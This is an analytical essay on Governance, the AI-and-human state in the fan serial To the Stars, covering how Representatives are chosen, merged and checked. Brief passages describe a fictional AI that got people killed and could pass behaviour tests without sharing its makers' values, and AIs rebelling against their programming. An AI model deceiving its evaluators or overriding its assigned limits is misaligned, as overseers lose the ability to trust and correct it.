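# Governance and the AI Representatives in Hieronym's "To the Stars"

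## The story, its world and why Governance was built

*To the Stars* is a science fiction serial by the pseudonymous writer Hieronym. It is fan fiction, a sequel to the Japanese animated series *Puella Magi Madoka Magica* set several centuries later, in the latter half of the 25th century. Hieronym began posting it on 24 September 2011, a few months after the series finished airing, according to *To the Stars (PMMM story)*, an entry in the fan-written encyclopedia Fanlore. The story is unfinished, and Hieronym warns new readers that it "updates slowly". In July 2021 it was 806,316 words long, according to Kim Morrissy of Anime News Network, whom Fanlore quotes.

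Much of that length describes a government. Humanity lives under a single state, called Governance, which AIs and humans staff together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, has credited Governance as an inspiration for the government of dath ilan, his invented world of competent institutions. LessWrong's *dath ilan* describes that world's single government, which is also called "Governance".

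The scholar Barbara Greene notes that critics and audiences have widely regarded the anime as groundbreaking since its 2011 premiere. In it, aliens called Incubators offer certain girls a contract. The Incubator grants the girl one wish and in exchange moves her soul from her body into a gem. She becomes a magical girl, who must fight demons that ordinary people cannot see. Her gem darkens as she fights or despairs. She clears it with grief cubes, small objects she takes from the demons, and she dies if she runs out of them.

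For centuries the magical girls hid from the rest of humanity and ran their own affairs through a secret organisation, the Mahou Shoujo Youkai or MSY. About twenty years before the story opens, aliens attacked without warning, for reasons no one has discovered. TV Tropes' *To the Stars*, a fan-written guide, calls them the Cephalopods and describes their weapons as well ahead of humanity's. The girls revealed themselves to fight the aliens. Special conscription acts now require every new magical girl to serve thirty years in the military, starting at once, and she may see combat at thirteen.

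### Life on Earth

The first chapter follows Shizuki Ryouko, a fourteen-year-old in Mitakihara City, through a single day. Earth has a planned economy, and for most of Ryouko's life the planners have had plenty to distribute. Most citizens live on a government income of Allocs (short for allocations), which they spend on whatever is still scarce. Productive work is voluntary, though some kinds earn extra Allocs, and people fill their days with physics, athletics or the tea ceremony. Medicine has made them clinically immortal, so Ryouko's father looks thirty although he is well over a hundred.

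The family's life is comfortable, with some odd gaps. They have self-making beds and a food synthesizer, but the synthesizer is broken and a technician would cost a lot. Their flat is cramped. The government allocates flats and prefers people to live in dense cities, which are more productive, better for the environment and easier to watch. Other restrictions come from what the story calls Governance ideology, the state's working principles about how people should live. Adults can do without sleep, but children must sleep, partly so that each generation knows something of the old human condition. People are expected to move their lips when they talk, although implants could carry most conversations silently.

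Ryouko is unhappy on Earth and can't quite say why. School has taught her that history was a long escape from hunger and want and that humanity is now building a perfect society, but "it didn't feel perfect to her." She wants to go into space, which the state reserves for colonists and soldiers, pricing pleasure flights so high that hardly anyone takes one. Others want to leave too. People who have tired of an endless life, or whose marriages have ended after sixty years, can join the military once they pass a hundred, and most don't come back. Ryouko's grandmother left that way, and her grandfather leaves next week. Her friend Simona, an exchange student who has seen much of the planet, complains that Earth has become a monoculture, with the same people and ideas everywhere, so anyone who doesn't fit in has to go to space. By evening, Ryouko has met an Incubator and made a wish to leave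 Earth.

The war has also begun to reduce the abundance. At breakfast her grandfather is furious that the government is cutting allocations again. Goods that used to be free now have prices, and the extra pay for useful work grows every month, so people who were happy as archaeologists are reconsidering their careers. Schools require a class in basic science and manufacturing in case the state has to abandon what it calls the "eudaimonic" economy (from the Greek for human flourishing) and tie a family's income to its output.

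### Scenes and epigraphs

The chapter opens with an extract from an official document. The Production and Allocation Machine, PAL, has projected that production will soon fall short of demand, given new military requirements. It recommends immediate cuts to every household's Allocs and includes a chart of the goods that will now require them. It consulted another system, CHAI, which expects morale to suffer but "civic unrest" to stay nominal. A final note records that the CEC, presumably the Central Economic Committee, a permanent body of Governance, adopted the recommendation unanimously under expedited procedures. A few paragraphs later, the grandfather is shouting at the news. Hieronym never states that the cut to the grandfather's Allocs is the one PAL recommended, but the placement of the extract suggests a connection.

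Readers learn about Governance in these two ways, from scenes and from epigraphs, and each calls for a different kind of caution. The scenes are told from a character's point of view. Ryouko is a bored fourteen-year-old who ends her explanation of the rule about sleep with "or something like that". The epigraphs give far more information, but somebody inside the story wrote each of them for a purpose. The other epigraph in chapter 1 comes from a set of guidelines that forbid middle school instructors to tell pupils more about the Incubators than the curriculum allows. The epigraph in chapter 12 is an article from an economics journal, which credits the MSY with a triumph of "capitalist economic thought" for the way it organised demon hunting and includes no views from the MSY's critics.

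An epigraph may also show the reader more than a citizen could see. Chapter 14 of *To the Stars* opens with a passage from Julian Bradshaw's history of the MSY, about the families that dominate it. Bradshaw praises these families for keeping the peace but also reports the standing complaint that they make the MSY less democratic than it claims to be. Brackets around every paragraph show that it is restricted to readers with a security clearance, so an ordinary buyer of the book would see none of the passage. Official accounts can also be false. TV Tropes describes a documentary about the evacuation of Lei Fang colony that shows the military coming to the rescue. People who had lived through the evacuation remembered nothing so desperate, and the heroic version dated from a time when Governance wanted reasons to build up its fleet.

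The fullest account of why Governance exists comes from documents of this kind. The blogger alicemaz reproduces several of them at length in *governance ideology*, an essay on the story's politics, and credits them to the story as a whole without naming a chapter or a fictional author. They read like a fairly dry textbook. Their fictional author, whoever that is, calls the founders' promises grandiose, which makes the documents more credible. They are probably the best evidence of the founders' motives, though they were written after the founders had won.

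### The Unification Wars and the United Front

The trouble began some four centuries before Ryouko's time. A scene in chapter 14 of *To the Stars* takes place in a virtual copy of a late 21st-century conference room with a view of the old Mitakihara skyline. The narrator says that camps of unemployed people seeking refuge in the city, huge public works and missile defences would soon change that skyline. The Unification Wars followed. A military text that Ryouko studies in chapter 12 still draws on them to explain that no army can hide its weaknesses from the enemy once every soldier can see so much of the battlefield.

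The United Front, which went on to found Governance, fought the Freedom Alliance, whose elite was known as the hyperclass. TV Tropes reports that many people deserted the Alliance before and during the wars, and that a group of its AIs, horrified by the hyperclass's atrocities, rebelled against their programming and joined the United Front. The claim is a fan's one-sentence summary and deserves less weight than Hieronym's own text. If it is right, AIs helped found Governance as allies who had chosen a side, which makes it easier to see why the victors gave them a share in the state.

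The United Front then had a ruined world to rebuild. Its Council promised "Eudaimonia on Earth", which meant the future people had always imagined, delivered by the government. The smaller promises included streets without congestion, easy air travel and an end to crime. The larger ones took the form of research programmes on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Project Eden aimed to make people clinically immortal, Project Janus to find a way to travel faster than light, and Project Icarus to collect so much sunlight by satellite that energy would be free.

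Chapter 1 shows roughly which of these promises were kept. People have achieved immortality and founded colonies around other stars. The city overcame congestion by stacking its roads, after flying vehicles proved impractical. Free energy is less certain, since solar collectors and wind turbines line the river where Ryouko goes to watch the starport, put there so that available energy isn't wasted. This is still a good record, and a government that had delivered this much could expect to be popular.

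Popularity was at least a large part of the aim. In the passage that alicemaz quotes, the directors of the United Front hoped to turn the populace's gratitude into permanent loyalty, and so entrench their ideology and their successor government "forever". They wanted this government to be "provably aligned with the populace's interests", indivisible, and so amorphous that nobody could attack it. It would have no personality and no *princeps*, the title of the early Roman emperors.

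The plan called for a government that was aligned with the people's interests and that nobody could attack. Being safe from attack is good for whoever designed the government, but it is good for the people only as long as the alignment holds. Having no single ruler helps with both aims, because there is no single position of power for an ambitious person to seize, but it also means there is nobody for an angry public to remove. The plan therefore depends on what "provably" means, which the story partly explains. According to TV Tropes, after earlier AIs had gone wrong and people had died, a researcher named Volokhov found equations that let engineers build human morals into an AI and verify that they are there. But the founders were promising a proof about a state made of a great many AIs and humans who argue with one another, and a proof about one AI falls some way short of that.

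### The Utilitarian AI Technocracy

Before Unification, many political thinkers had wanted a different system from Governance, a Utilitarian AI Technocracy. Utilitarians judge a policy by the total welfare it produces. The name therefore suggests that AIs would estimate this total for every available policy, and the state would adopt the one with the highest estimate without any need for debate or voting.

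According to the passage in alicemaz, the founders designed Governance to give results "as close as mathematically possible" to the Technocracy's, but through radically different internal mechanics. Its formal title is an "AI-mediated Human-interpretable Abstracted Democracy". Instead of one great calculation, it uses Representatives, who are AIs and enhanced humans. Each argues as strongly as they can for one assigned interest, and they reach decisions together in committees. "Abstracted" seems to refer to those interests, which may be as concrete as the particle physicists of one city or as general as science and technology. "Human-interpretable" means that an ordinary person could look up the meeting behind a decision and follow what happened.

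PAL's cut to the Allocs shows how small the difference between Governance and a Technocracy can be in practice. A Technocracy facing the same shortage would presumably have run the same projections and made the same cut. Under Governance a machine also makes the projections, but a committee has to adopt its recommendation. There should be a record of Representatives discussing whether households should bear the loss, though it may be short because they agreed quickly and unanimously.

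Governance is meant to reach the same results as a Technocracy, but it answers the objection that no human being could follow or take part in a Technocracy's decision-making. It does little for people who object to what a Technocracy would decide, fearing for instance that it would sacrifice a few people whenever the calculation favoured it. A system built to copy the Technocracy's results will copy the bad ones too, except where something outside the calculation, such as a protected right, prevents it.

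alicemaz takes a warmer view. On this reading Governance puts human values and moral intuitions at the centre and so escapes the dream of a "heartless yet logical totalitarian utility function". It has efficiency to spare, thanks to its AIs, and spends some of it on things worth more than efficiency. There is support for this in the wording, because "as close as mathematically possible" concedes that the two systems will sometimes differ, and human judgement could live in that gap. How wide the gap is remains unclear. The founders, on the textbook's account, were trying to make it as small as they could, and in a grave enough emergency the state's own plans would close it by merging the top of the government into a single mind. The essay is persuasive about what Governance feels like, less so about what it was for.

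### Three aims and a mixed result

The textbook passages in alicemaz list three official aims for the structure. The first is to have the benefits of democracy without its faults. The government should respond to citizens' welfare, give them a sense of empowerment and keep unrest low. It should avoid slow democratic procedure, the influence of charisma and special interests, and direct voting, which the planners considered a poor signal of what people need. The second aim is to bring AIs into human society, respecting their sentience and using their power, without setting them against humans or favouring either. The third is to govern in a human-interpretable way whenever possible, so that interested citizens can watch and understand the process.

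The carefully worded democratic aim is to give citizens a *sense* of empowerment, which a government could do without giving them any power. Low unrest also benefits rulers at least as much as the ruled. PAL's memo reflects the same priorities. PAL acknowledges that morale will suffer but goes ahead because unrest will not rise.

The textbook describes Governance's success in achieving its aims as "mixed," and chapter 1 supplies some reasons why. The state provides very well for most people's welfare, and it offers those it fails a chance to go to war. Empowerment is harder to find. When the allocations fall, Ryouko's grandfather rages at the wall and her mother tells him that he knows what the situation is. They seem to treat the decision as beyond their control, and neither thinks of looking up the meeting or finding out who argued on their behalf.

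The openness also has exceptions. Information Restriction Acts are meant to keep the public, especially girls of recruitment age, from learning what a contract with an Incubator involves, including how many magical girls die in their first combat assignment. The acts are nearly useless at keeping this secret. Ryouko has found most of the forbidden figures by searching the internet, and she makes her wish anyway.

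## How Representatives are chosen and how they reach a decision

In the textbook passages that alicemaz reproduces, Representatives defend interests as narrow as the "Particle Physicists of Mitakihara City" and as broad as "Science and Technology", which is closer to a cause and matters to people who aren't scientists. The government's constituents also include "True Sentients", apparently AIs with full minds of their own, so an AI may argue for others on a committee and also have a Representative of its own.

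### Choosing a Representative

The Directorate, Governance's sovereign body, decides who becomes a Representative. It creates an AI for the job or appoints a human, and it can retire either one. The specialised Machine for Allocation of Representation (MAR) advises the Directorate. An AI Representative is programmed to be committed to the interest it represents, while a human Representative gets instructions.

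Nobody votes in this procedure. A particle physicist in Mitakihara, for example, doesn't choose her Representative and has no obvious way to dismiss one who argues badly. The selection is also somewhat circular, because the Directorate picks the lowest-level Representatives, who combine into broader ones and eventually into the Directorate itself. If the Directorate no longer wanted to hear from a group, it could retire that group's Representative, and MAR could only advise against it.

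alicemaz sees a good deal to admire here all the same. Real democracies represent people by where they live and leave their other interests to activists and lobbyists. People with a rare disease, scattered over a whole country, will never be a majority in any district, and they may be too poor or too ill to lobby. Under Governance they could simply have a Representative. alicemaz also thinks that more public involvement in the details of policy can only make a government less able to act, and that the public should guide specialists instead of doing their work. That is a reasonable defence of expert advocates, but a weaker one of letting the Directorate choose them.

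In chapter 1 of *To the Stars*, Tomoe Mami, a magical girl and field marshal, says that she holds her place in the military only because "we demanded representation". The other officers still treat her as an outsider. The army isn't a committee of Representatives, but the episode suggests that a group with something the state badly needs will want its own members to represent it.

### Deciding who sits on a question

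Some committees are permanent, such as the Central Economic Committee, and others exist only for a single question. Special supervisory committees, advised by specialist AIs, decide which committee gets a question and who sits on it. They do this by calculating how much better or worse off the decision would make each Representative's constituents (its marginal utility), and they give more affected groups a stronger claim to a seat.

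Which groups get a seat depends heavily on how the supervisory committee measures a decision's effects on them. Suppose that a plan to save electricity would reduce the welfare of each of Mitakihara's 200 particle physicists by 50 units, because their experiments would stop at night, and raise that of each of 20 million other residents by a thousandth of a unit. The physicists would lose 10,000 units in total and the residents would gain 20,000. The residents have the stronger claim to a seat if the committee compares totals, but the physicists' claim is 50,000 times stronger if it compares the effect on each person. The committee could seat both groups, but it can't seat every affected group, since any large decision affects almost everybody a little. The textbook describes the exact process as "too involved to discuss here".

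The calculation also has to come before the debate. Working out whom a decision will affect requires predicting what it will do to everyone, which is much of the work the rejected Utilitarian AI Technocracy would have done. Governance uses the prediction to choose the participants, who can then dispute it. But if the prediction misses the harm to some group, that group may have nobody in the debate to point out the mistake.

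### How merging works

Representatives can merge, directly or through an advisory AI, to form a super-Representative that defends a broader interest. Super-Representatives can merge again, and so on up to the Directorate. Every Representative below the highest level belongs to several super-Representatives, each of which contains many Representatives.

In an invented example, the particle physicists of Mitakihara want a new accelerator, but the only suitable site is where the city hopes to build flats. Their Representative merges with the Representatives of particle physicists in other cities, and the result merges with those of the chemists and nanoengineers to form Science and Technology. This super-Representative wants the accelerator, though it might be just as happy to have it built elsewhere. The physicists' Representative also merges with those of Mitakihara's families, musicians and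 factories to form a super-Representative for the whole city, which wants the flats. The two super-Representatives take opposite sides in committee, even though both include the physicists' Representative.

A physicist who wants both an accelerator and a bigger flat may belong to two groups. If the system put her in only one, it would have to decide which of these mattered more. At higher levels, the two super-Representatives would merge with others, until the Directorate had to weigh research and housing for everyone.

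Merging also deals with a problem that Governance creates by making Representatives argue as strongly as possible for opposed interests, which leaves them no reason to settle. alicemaz argues that merging two Representatives into a single consciousness lets them trade one interest against the other without deadlock. The merged mind is like someone with a job offer abroad and a sick parent at home, who cares about both and has to choose. The essay contrasts this with the US Congress, where senators routinely filibuster and the majority keeps finding ways around it, such as putting policy into budget bills that the filibuster can't stop.

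Merging may hide a minority's objection, though this is an inference from the design. The super-Representative for Mitakihara is already arguing for flats when it enters the committee. It may have weighed the physicists' loss carefully, but it did so inside its own mind, before the meeting began. If only the city has a seat, nobody present has the duty to press the physicists' case as strongly as possible, which was the reason for giving them a Representative. An observer couldn't tell whether the physicists had lost narrowly or had barely counted. A group that is slightly outweighed in every merger could disappear from the argument long before the Directorate hears it.

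The textbook's author mentions that Representatives must be able to subdivide into more specific ones as well as merge, so one possible remedy is for the physicists' Representative to separate from the city and take its own seat. But a supervisory committee decides who sits, and it relies on the calculation of marginal utility, so the remedy is only as reliable as that calculation.

### Members and meetings

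Committees meet in virtual reality under accelerated time, usually as fast as the computers allow, and most Representatives attend more than one meeting at once. Nearly 47% of Representatives are human. They can keep up because they are "the most heavily enhanced humans alive", with extensive changes to the cortex, partial backups of their brains, some memories stored outside their heads and a constant connection to the computing grid. They can follow several meetings while eating lunch. Each works with an advisory AI, which takes over some of the tasks and watches for corruption.

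When a human Representative speaks in a meeting, some of the work behind the speech has happened in the grid, so the figure of 47% probably overstates how much of the thinking is human.

The magical girl Yuma Chitose, whom Mami describes in chapter 1 as "Government", seems to live this way. According to TV Tropes' *Characters / To the Stars*, a fan-written guide to the cast, most of Yuma's consciousness is taking part in government meetings at any given time. She has an advisory AI, and she goes without sleep and heals the damage with magic. She is more than four hundred years old but has the body of a nine-year-old, and she gets her way in most of her meetings by using her cuteness, which works even on machines. If the guide is right, Governance has not limited the influence of charisma as well as it was supposed to.

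Meetings follow ordinary human form, with presentations, discussion, arguments and the occasional virtual fistfight. It is unclear from the textbook who fights, or whether the AIs take part. Chapter 14 of *To the Stars* gives some idea of the style, although the meeting it describes is held by the magical girls' own organisation, the MSY, rather than Governance. Yuma, Mami and their friend Kyouko sit at a virtual conference table with juice, soda and tea. Yuma presses a button on a remote control to show each picture, although she is really sending the pictures with her mind. The narrator calls this "a bit of theatre" left over from a lifetime of meetings. Kyouko loses her temper and gets up to look out of the window before coming back, and near the end she picks Yuma up and carries her about. The three settle one item when Yuma asks, "So consensus?" and the others agree.

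The three could presumably have exchanged the same information much faster. But Kyouko needed the walk to the window before she would accept that nothing could be done, and a quicker format might have left her out of the consensus. Governance may have a similar reason for holding its own meetings in a slower, human format, besides wanting citizens to be able to follow them.

It is harder to judge how human the AIs are in these meetings. PAL, the machine that plans production, writes its memo in chapter 1 in the first person and ends with regret: "Unfortunately, times have changed." But PAL appears there as an adviser, and one polite sentence is weak evidence of a personality. TV Tropes describes livelier AIs. Their avatars wear an "I/O" mark so that people can tell them from humans, which suggests that people otherwise might not. Yuma's advisory AI says, "Anyway, I'm just here to say hi."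 Clarisse, a computer implanted in Ryouko, names herself after Ryouko's childhood hero, develops a dry wit and wonders whether she has a soul. These AIs are companions to particular people, and a Representative has less need to be personable. Still, they show that Hieronym's AIs can have personalities, and a committee of such AIs could plausibly quarrel.

### Scale, the Bureaucracy and carrying decisions out

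All this takes an estimated 31% of Earth's computing power, and it lets Governance decide very quickly by any human standard.

At city level and below, Governance hands decisions to a simpler system called the Bureaucracy, staffed by low-level Sentients, semi-Sentients and human Government Servants. The physicists of Mitakihara therefore have a Representative for questions that extend beyond their city, while the Bureaucracy handles most questions within it. Many citizens probably deal with the Bureaucracy more often than with any other part of the state.

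According to alicemaz, once a committee has decided, Governance "acts in harmony with itself" to carry the decision out, while Representatives go on debating and adjusting it. The story gives some reason to doubt that decisions are carried out so reliably. The MSY has handed part of the supply of grief cubes, which magical girls need to survive, to the government. In chapter 1 Kyouko reports that squads at the front sometimes receive far too few, apparently at random, and that girls are dying. She insists that computers no longer make such mistakes. By chapter 14 Mami has found that the recorded deliveries are larger than what the squads received, while Yuma can find nothing wrong with the distribution systems. None of them knows the cause yet.

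### The ration cut from start to finish

The war leads to the cut to the Allocs in chapter 1. PAL forecasts a shortage based on updated military requirements from an entity called MAISL. It wants the cut to fall on civilian organisations as well as households, "distributed regressively down the volunteer productivity scale", which seems to mean that people who do the least useful work lose the most. After CHAI forecasts little unrest, the CEC adopts the plan unanimously.

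The committee's unanimous vote for the cut is curious, because the cut treats citizens very unequally. A nanoengineer would lose little, while a specialist in the tea ceremony might lose a lot. Governance may include a Representative for tea masters, with a duty to oppose the cut as strongly as possible. Perhaps the shortage left nothing to argue about, or perhaps that Representative had already merged into a broader one, which weighed the tea masters' loss against the danger of losing the war and accepted it. Merging should produce a unanimous vote when it works well, but it would also produce one if it had absorbed the objectors, and the memo doesn't show which happened.

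Ryouko's family hears of a cut over breakfast. Her parents receive the news directly in their heads, but Ryouko finds the feed distracting and has to ask what her grandfather is shouting about. Her mother says sarcastically that his "extra allocation" will tide them over, since the family will apparently receive Allocs when he joins the army. If this is the cut that PAL recommended, the army's needs have both reduced the family's income and made a soldier's allocation more valuable to them. Her mother doesn't want the extra allocation and says, "I just want him to know we don't need the Allocs."

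The family's situation doesn't reliably show how much harm the cut does, though, because according to TV Tropes, Ryouko's mother has been sabotaging the household's finances for years, hoping to make her daughter less likely to become a magical girl.

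## How Representatives are kept faithful and what citizens can check

If the tea masters have a Representative, and it gave in too easily over the Allocs, Governance would rely mostly on internal checks to catch the failure. It checks AIs and humans differently.

### Verifying the AIs

Engineers set an AI's character before it takes office. They use Volokhov's equations for human morals, which led to what TV Tropes calls the Trusted Computing Framework.

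In a fictional interview dated 2146, the Turing Award winner Vladimir Volokhov explains how he found the equations. A reader quotes the interview in the comments on *Three Fables of Magical Girls and Longtermism*, a LessWrong post about the anime. Volokhov was running a laboratory when news broke of the Pretoria Scandal, in which an AI had got people killed. The AI knew that people would disapprove of what it had done, but nobody could ever make it understand why.

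An AI like that can predict which behaviour will please its makers, so it could pass a test of behaviour without sharing their values. Volokhov instead looked inside the AIs. The night after the scandal, he and Laplace, the laboratory's own AI, were going through memory dumps and activity traces from many AIs when he saw the answer. Working it out properly took another year. The reader who quotes the interview adds that the story elsewhere describes the solution as a chain of AIs designing further AIs, with a mathematically provable framework correcting errors, until the output stops changing. A chain could presumably settle on a bad design as easily as on a good one, so a lot depends on the error correction and on whether someone has correctly defined what counts as an error.

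According to a note to the interview, a girl made a wish on the day of Volokhov's insight, so magic may have given him the idea. That doesn't make the equations less sound, since a mathematician can check a proof wherever the idea came from. But it means Hieronym doesn't have to show how ordinary research would have led to the same idea.

Good morals are also only part of what a Representative needs. A decent AI could still be a weak advocate for tea masters, perhaps because its decency led it to decide that soldiers needed the resources more. Its commitment to its constituents comes from separate programming. The desertion of AIs from the Freedom Alliance suggests that in an extreme case a Representative's morals would override that commitment, which might reassure a citizen worried about massacres more than one worried about her ration. It is unclear whether Volokhov's methods had shaped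 the AIs who deserted.

### Watching the humans

Nobody can run Volokhov's equations on a human being, so Governance monitors its human Representatives while they work. Each Representative's advisory AI watches her for "signs of corruption or insufficient dedication", according to the textbook passages in alicemaz. This is a strong check in one way, because she would struggle to hide a bribe from an AI that does part of her thinking. But the AI is both her assistant and her inspector, and human institutions usually try to separate those jobs because people go easy on close colleagues.

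An AI checks Representatives for insufficient dedication, which is an odd thing to look for in a politician. Suppose the Representative of Mitakihara's physicists is persuaded by the city's case for building flats. In a parliament this might pass for open-mindedness, but under Governance it could be a fault, because her job is to argue as strongly as possible and leave the weighing to the mergers. This makes some sense, as does expecting a defence lawyer not to announce in court that her client is guilty. But it means the AI has to judge how hard she is trying. The AI presumably reports to the Directorate, which can retire a Representative of either kind.

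Dedication can also conflict with honesty. In chapter 14 of *To the Stars*, Yuma, Mami and Kyouko are trying to find out who planted dangerous grief cubes near Ryouko. Yuma has looked into a research director named Joanne Valentin, and she tells the others what Valentin's psychiatrist wrote about her dead-end career and lack of friends. Earlier in the meeting, Yuma says she is "obviously" not going to blow the whistle on Ryouko's father, whom Kyouko then accuses of cheating. Yuma's exact office is uncertain, but if she represents magical girls, she is serving her constituents devotedly in all of this. Her advisory AI would find her dedicated, but whether it would also find her corrupt depends on whether using privileged access to help one's own side counts as corruption.

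A different test addresses the worry that such heavily enhanced people might stop being human in any sense that matters. Each must meet the Volokhov Criterion, which requires that she still be a sane, functioning human when all her network connections are cut. She is checked regularly, and if she fails, she undergoes "partial reintegration" into her own body until she passes. The phrase suggests that some Representatives' minds come to extend far beyond their bodies.

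The criterion is a reasonable minimum, but meeting it is only weak evidence of faithfulness, because a sane person can be corrupt. The test also doesn't seem to include asking the Representative, when she is thinking with only her own brain, whether she still agrees with what she argued for in the grid. She might pass even if she would be appalled by it or couldn't follow it.

The textbook lists "absolute incorruptibility" among the demands of the job and treats the problem of fitting humans into it as solved. alicemaz admires Governance but doesn't think anyone can design an incorruptible system. The essay argues that any class which takes on duties in exchange for privileges will eventually arrange to pass the privileges on to its children, so all anyone can do is cultivate public virtue. The great families of the MSY, who handed companies from mother to daughter, fit this pattern well.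 Human Representatives who don't age wouldn't need heirs, because they could stay in office. Governance's best reply is probably that the monitors are AIs with verified morals and no children to favour.

### Looking up a meeting

Citizens outside the system can check a decision by looking up the committee meeting behind it and reviewing it. According to the textbook, the whole convoluted structure exists to preserve this possibility, "at least theoretically". The machines could work faster if they solved the underlying optimisation problems directly, but then nobody watching would understand what they saw. alicemaz compares this choice to one made by programmers, who can use part of the gain when computers double in power to make their tools more pleasant to work with and still keep much of the extra speed. The essay treats it as good in itself that people can understand their government,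 "even if largely theoretical".

Citizens may be able to check the committees' records only in theory, because there could be too much to watch. If a committee ran a thousand times faster than ordinary life, a meeting that took one minute of ordinary time would contain almost seventeen hours of talk. If a citizen spent two days watching it, the committee could meanwhile have sat for more than five years of its own time. Its members were also attending other meetings at the same moment, so a concession that looks baffling in one record may make sense only beside another. She could ask an AI to pick out the important parts, but her check on the AIs would then depend on an AI's judgement.

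Still, not every citizen has to read the records. Many people on Earth have endless time and unusual hobbies, and a few of them could study the Central Economic Committee as others study archaeology. If one of them found that a Representative had sat silently through a meeting, the news could quickly reach every household. Knowing that someone might be reading could keep Representatives careful. Open records in real countries work in much the same way, since hardly anyone reads a planning committee's minutes but a journalist might.

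It is less clear what the reader could do next. She can't dismiss the silent Representative or vote against anyone who appointed it. Representatives go on adjusting decisions after making them, so a good argument could still have an effect, but only if somebody with a seat took it up. She could write to her Representative, to MAR or to the Directorate, but the textbook doesn't describe any duty for them to answer.

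### Secrets and surveillance

The right to review is supposed to cover "each and every decision", which is difficult to reconcile with how much the state keeps from its citizens. The guidelines for middle school instructors in chapter 1 of *To the Stars* concede that ethics requires some basic teaching about the sacrifices a wish entails, but weigh this against "the greater good of Human society". Instructors may not say more until pupils are past recruitment age, at about twenty, and the guidelines call this silence an instructor's "responsibility as a citizen". An instructor who breaks the ban loses her post immediately and may face further punishment.

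Pupils like Ryouko can get around the Information Restriction Acts online, but the rule for teachers is probably much easier to enforce, because thirty pupils hear what a teacher says. So a fourteen-year-old can get the facts from strangers online but not from a teacher who knows her and could help her think about them.

A committee presumably adopted the Acts, and it almost certainly discussed how many girls die and what would happen to recruitment if girls knew the number. Any pupil can read the figures if the record of that meeting is open. If it is closed, the promise about every decision has exceptions, and citizens may have no way to find out how many.

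The story's world has a system for making such exceptions. A key to the redacted history in chapter 14 of *To the Stars* explains that the number beside each bracket gives the clearance a reader needs, so there are presumably several levels. In chapter 1, Ryouko can see that the newer defence stations have a different shape, but the military has classified the specifications and nobody outside it knows the reason for the change. alicemaz mentions that, because of the war, someone is already secretly breaking Governance's strict limits on modifying the human body. A state at war has decent reasons to hide the design of its defences, but weaker ones to hide how a few families came to dominate the MSY, which is the subject of the redacted history.

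The authorities also keep demon hunts secret. Magical girls travel through the air between Mitakihara's transport tubes, and although sentries watch that airspace, the authorities delete the girls' movements from the daily records. They don't want residents to work out where the demons are, in case people panic or, just as likely, come to watch. The fear of spectators is plausible because residents are so bored, but the secrecy also keeps them from judging whether their own street is safe.

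The same people can't move about unseen themselves. Surveillance grids cover the public transport channels. In chapter 1, Mami, a field marshal, wants to visit Kyouko without leaving a trace, so she gets into her vehicle, climbs out the far side and jumps into the open air, where record scrubbing will hide her. The state's own secrecy created this gap, and ordinary citizens on the walkway can't use it. TV Tropes calls all this "less sinister" than most fiction about an all-seeing state but says the Orwellian undertones are unavoidable, which seems about right.

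Governance isn't responsible for all the spying in the story. In chapter 12 of *To the Stars*, a cloaked drone the size of a fly clings to Ryouko's hair as she leaves home, with no hint of who sent it. Two chapters later, Kyouko mentions that she has a woman named Risa Flores following Ryouko, which she arranged on her own authority.

Chapter 14 also gives a reason to doubt the records themselves. Yuma has examined the surveillance feeds for the place where the dangerous grief cubes appeared. They show nothing, and she can find no evidence of tampering, yet she says, "I'm sure it's been tampered with." Nobody in the story suggests that committee records have been altered too. But if Yuma, with all her access, can't prove that someone altered a feed, a hobbyist reviewing old meetings has little hope of detecting a skilled forgery.

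### Governing without a vote

Citizens don't vote on ordinary decisions. The designers considered direct voting a poor signal, and they had a point, since a ballot records which side a person is on but not how much she stands to lose. If Mitakihara voted on whether to stop the physicists' experiments at night, 200 people would lose to 20 million, whether the experiments were a pastime or their life's work. An estimate of everyone's welfare can reflect that difference. A candidate's charm or a lobby's advertisements can't sway it either.

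A vote is a signal, but it also lets the public remove the people in charge. alicemaz recognises this, counting external checks on the government among the things that distinguish a republic from a dictatorship and listing election by secret ballot first among those on the American federal government. But alicemaz then argues that no particular mechanism is indispensable: "Not even voting is truly sacred". On this view, the sovereign must be able to act, but within limits that make it serve the many and protect the core rights of all. alicemaz hopes that Governance's kind of representation will one day succeed republican democracy as "something more democratic".

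The weak point in this defence is the essay's idea that the public should only guide its specialists. Guiding a specialist requires being able to stop her when she goes wrong, as a patient can refuse an operation without knowing any surgery. On a generous reading of chapter 1, Ryouko's grandfather had a Representative to argue his case over the Allocs, CHAI modelled his morale, and he heard promptly through the news, but he still couldn't refuse the cut. A single voter in a democracy can't refuse one either, but voters acting together can throw out the government that made it, and the next government will remember that.

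Governance has a partial substitute in its forecasts of unrest. PAL asked CHAI about unrest before recommending the cut, and if CHAI had forecast riots, PAL might have recommended something milder. The public's anger can therefore restrain the state before anybody acts on it. But this gives the most weight to people who are likely to riot, and tea masters probably aren't. It also gives the state a reason to make people calmer, which is easier than making them better off.

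The contract with the Incubator is an exception because a girl must agree to it to become a magical girl, but the authorities try to influence her decision. Chapter 1 mentions in passing parents' "illegal discouragement" of their daughters, so talking a daughter out of the contract is apparently a crime. In chapter 14, Yuma shows her friends the next model of a talking Incubator doll that invites children to make a contract. She explains that it has to be cute because "These kinds of things affect recruitment." She says that "we" distribute the dolls, which could mean the MSY or the government. TV Tropes observes that government propaganda can lie to potential magical girls, although the Incubators still may not.

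The designers could have asked people directly more often. Their plans for the fourth and last emergency level require the approval of ninety percent of human citizens and AIs, so they evidently thought an estimate would not be enough for at least one decision.

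## What limits Governance and when the limits lift

Citizens can't vote the Directorate out, so they depend on limits on what it may do to them. Only the Core Rights bind it. The state also follows the rules that make up Governance ideology, but the Directorate can presumably revise those as it sees fit.

### The Core Rights

Hieronym never lists the Core Rights. alicemaz thinks they include freedom of religion and a right of exit, which would let people leave an abusive family, an organisation or one of the half-independent colonies.

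The story gives firmer support to two other items. When the state suspends the Core Rights in a grave enough emergency, it "recovers its powers of execution, summary imprisonment, and so forth", according to the textbook, so it presumably can't execute people or imprison them without trial in ordinary times. The Core Rights also seem to forbid mind control. TV Tropes reports that Governance intervened in at least one rogue colony because its rulers were violating the Core Rights by using mind-control devices on the citizens. If that summary is right, the rights apply to colonial rulers as well as the Directorate, and Governance will use force to uphold them.

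Freedom of religion at least fits the events of chapter 1 of *To the Stars*. Kyouko leads the Cult of Hope, a new religion for magical girls, from a church she rebuilt with the Cult's donations. The older churches are complaining about her again, but she says they "can't touch me, and they know it." TV Tropes also mentions a few religious people who refuse the implants that nearly everyone else has. The right of exit is more doubtful, because ordinary people can hardly leave Earth and a magical girl can't leave the military for thirty years.

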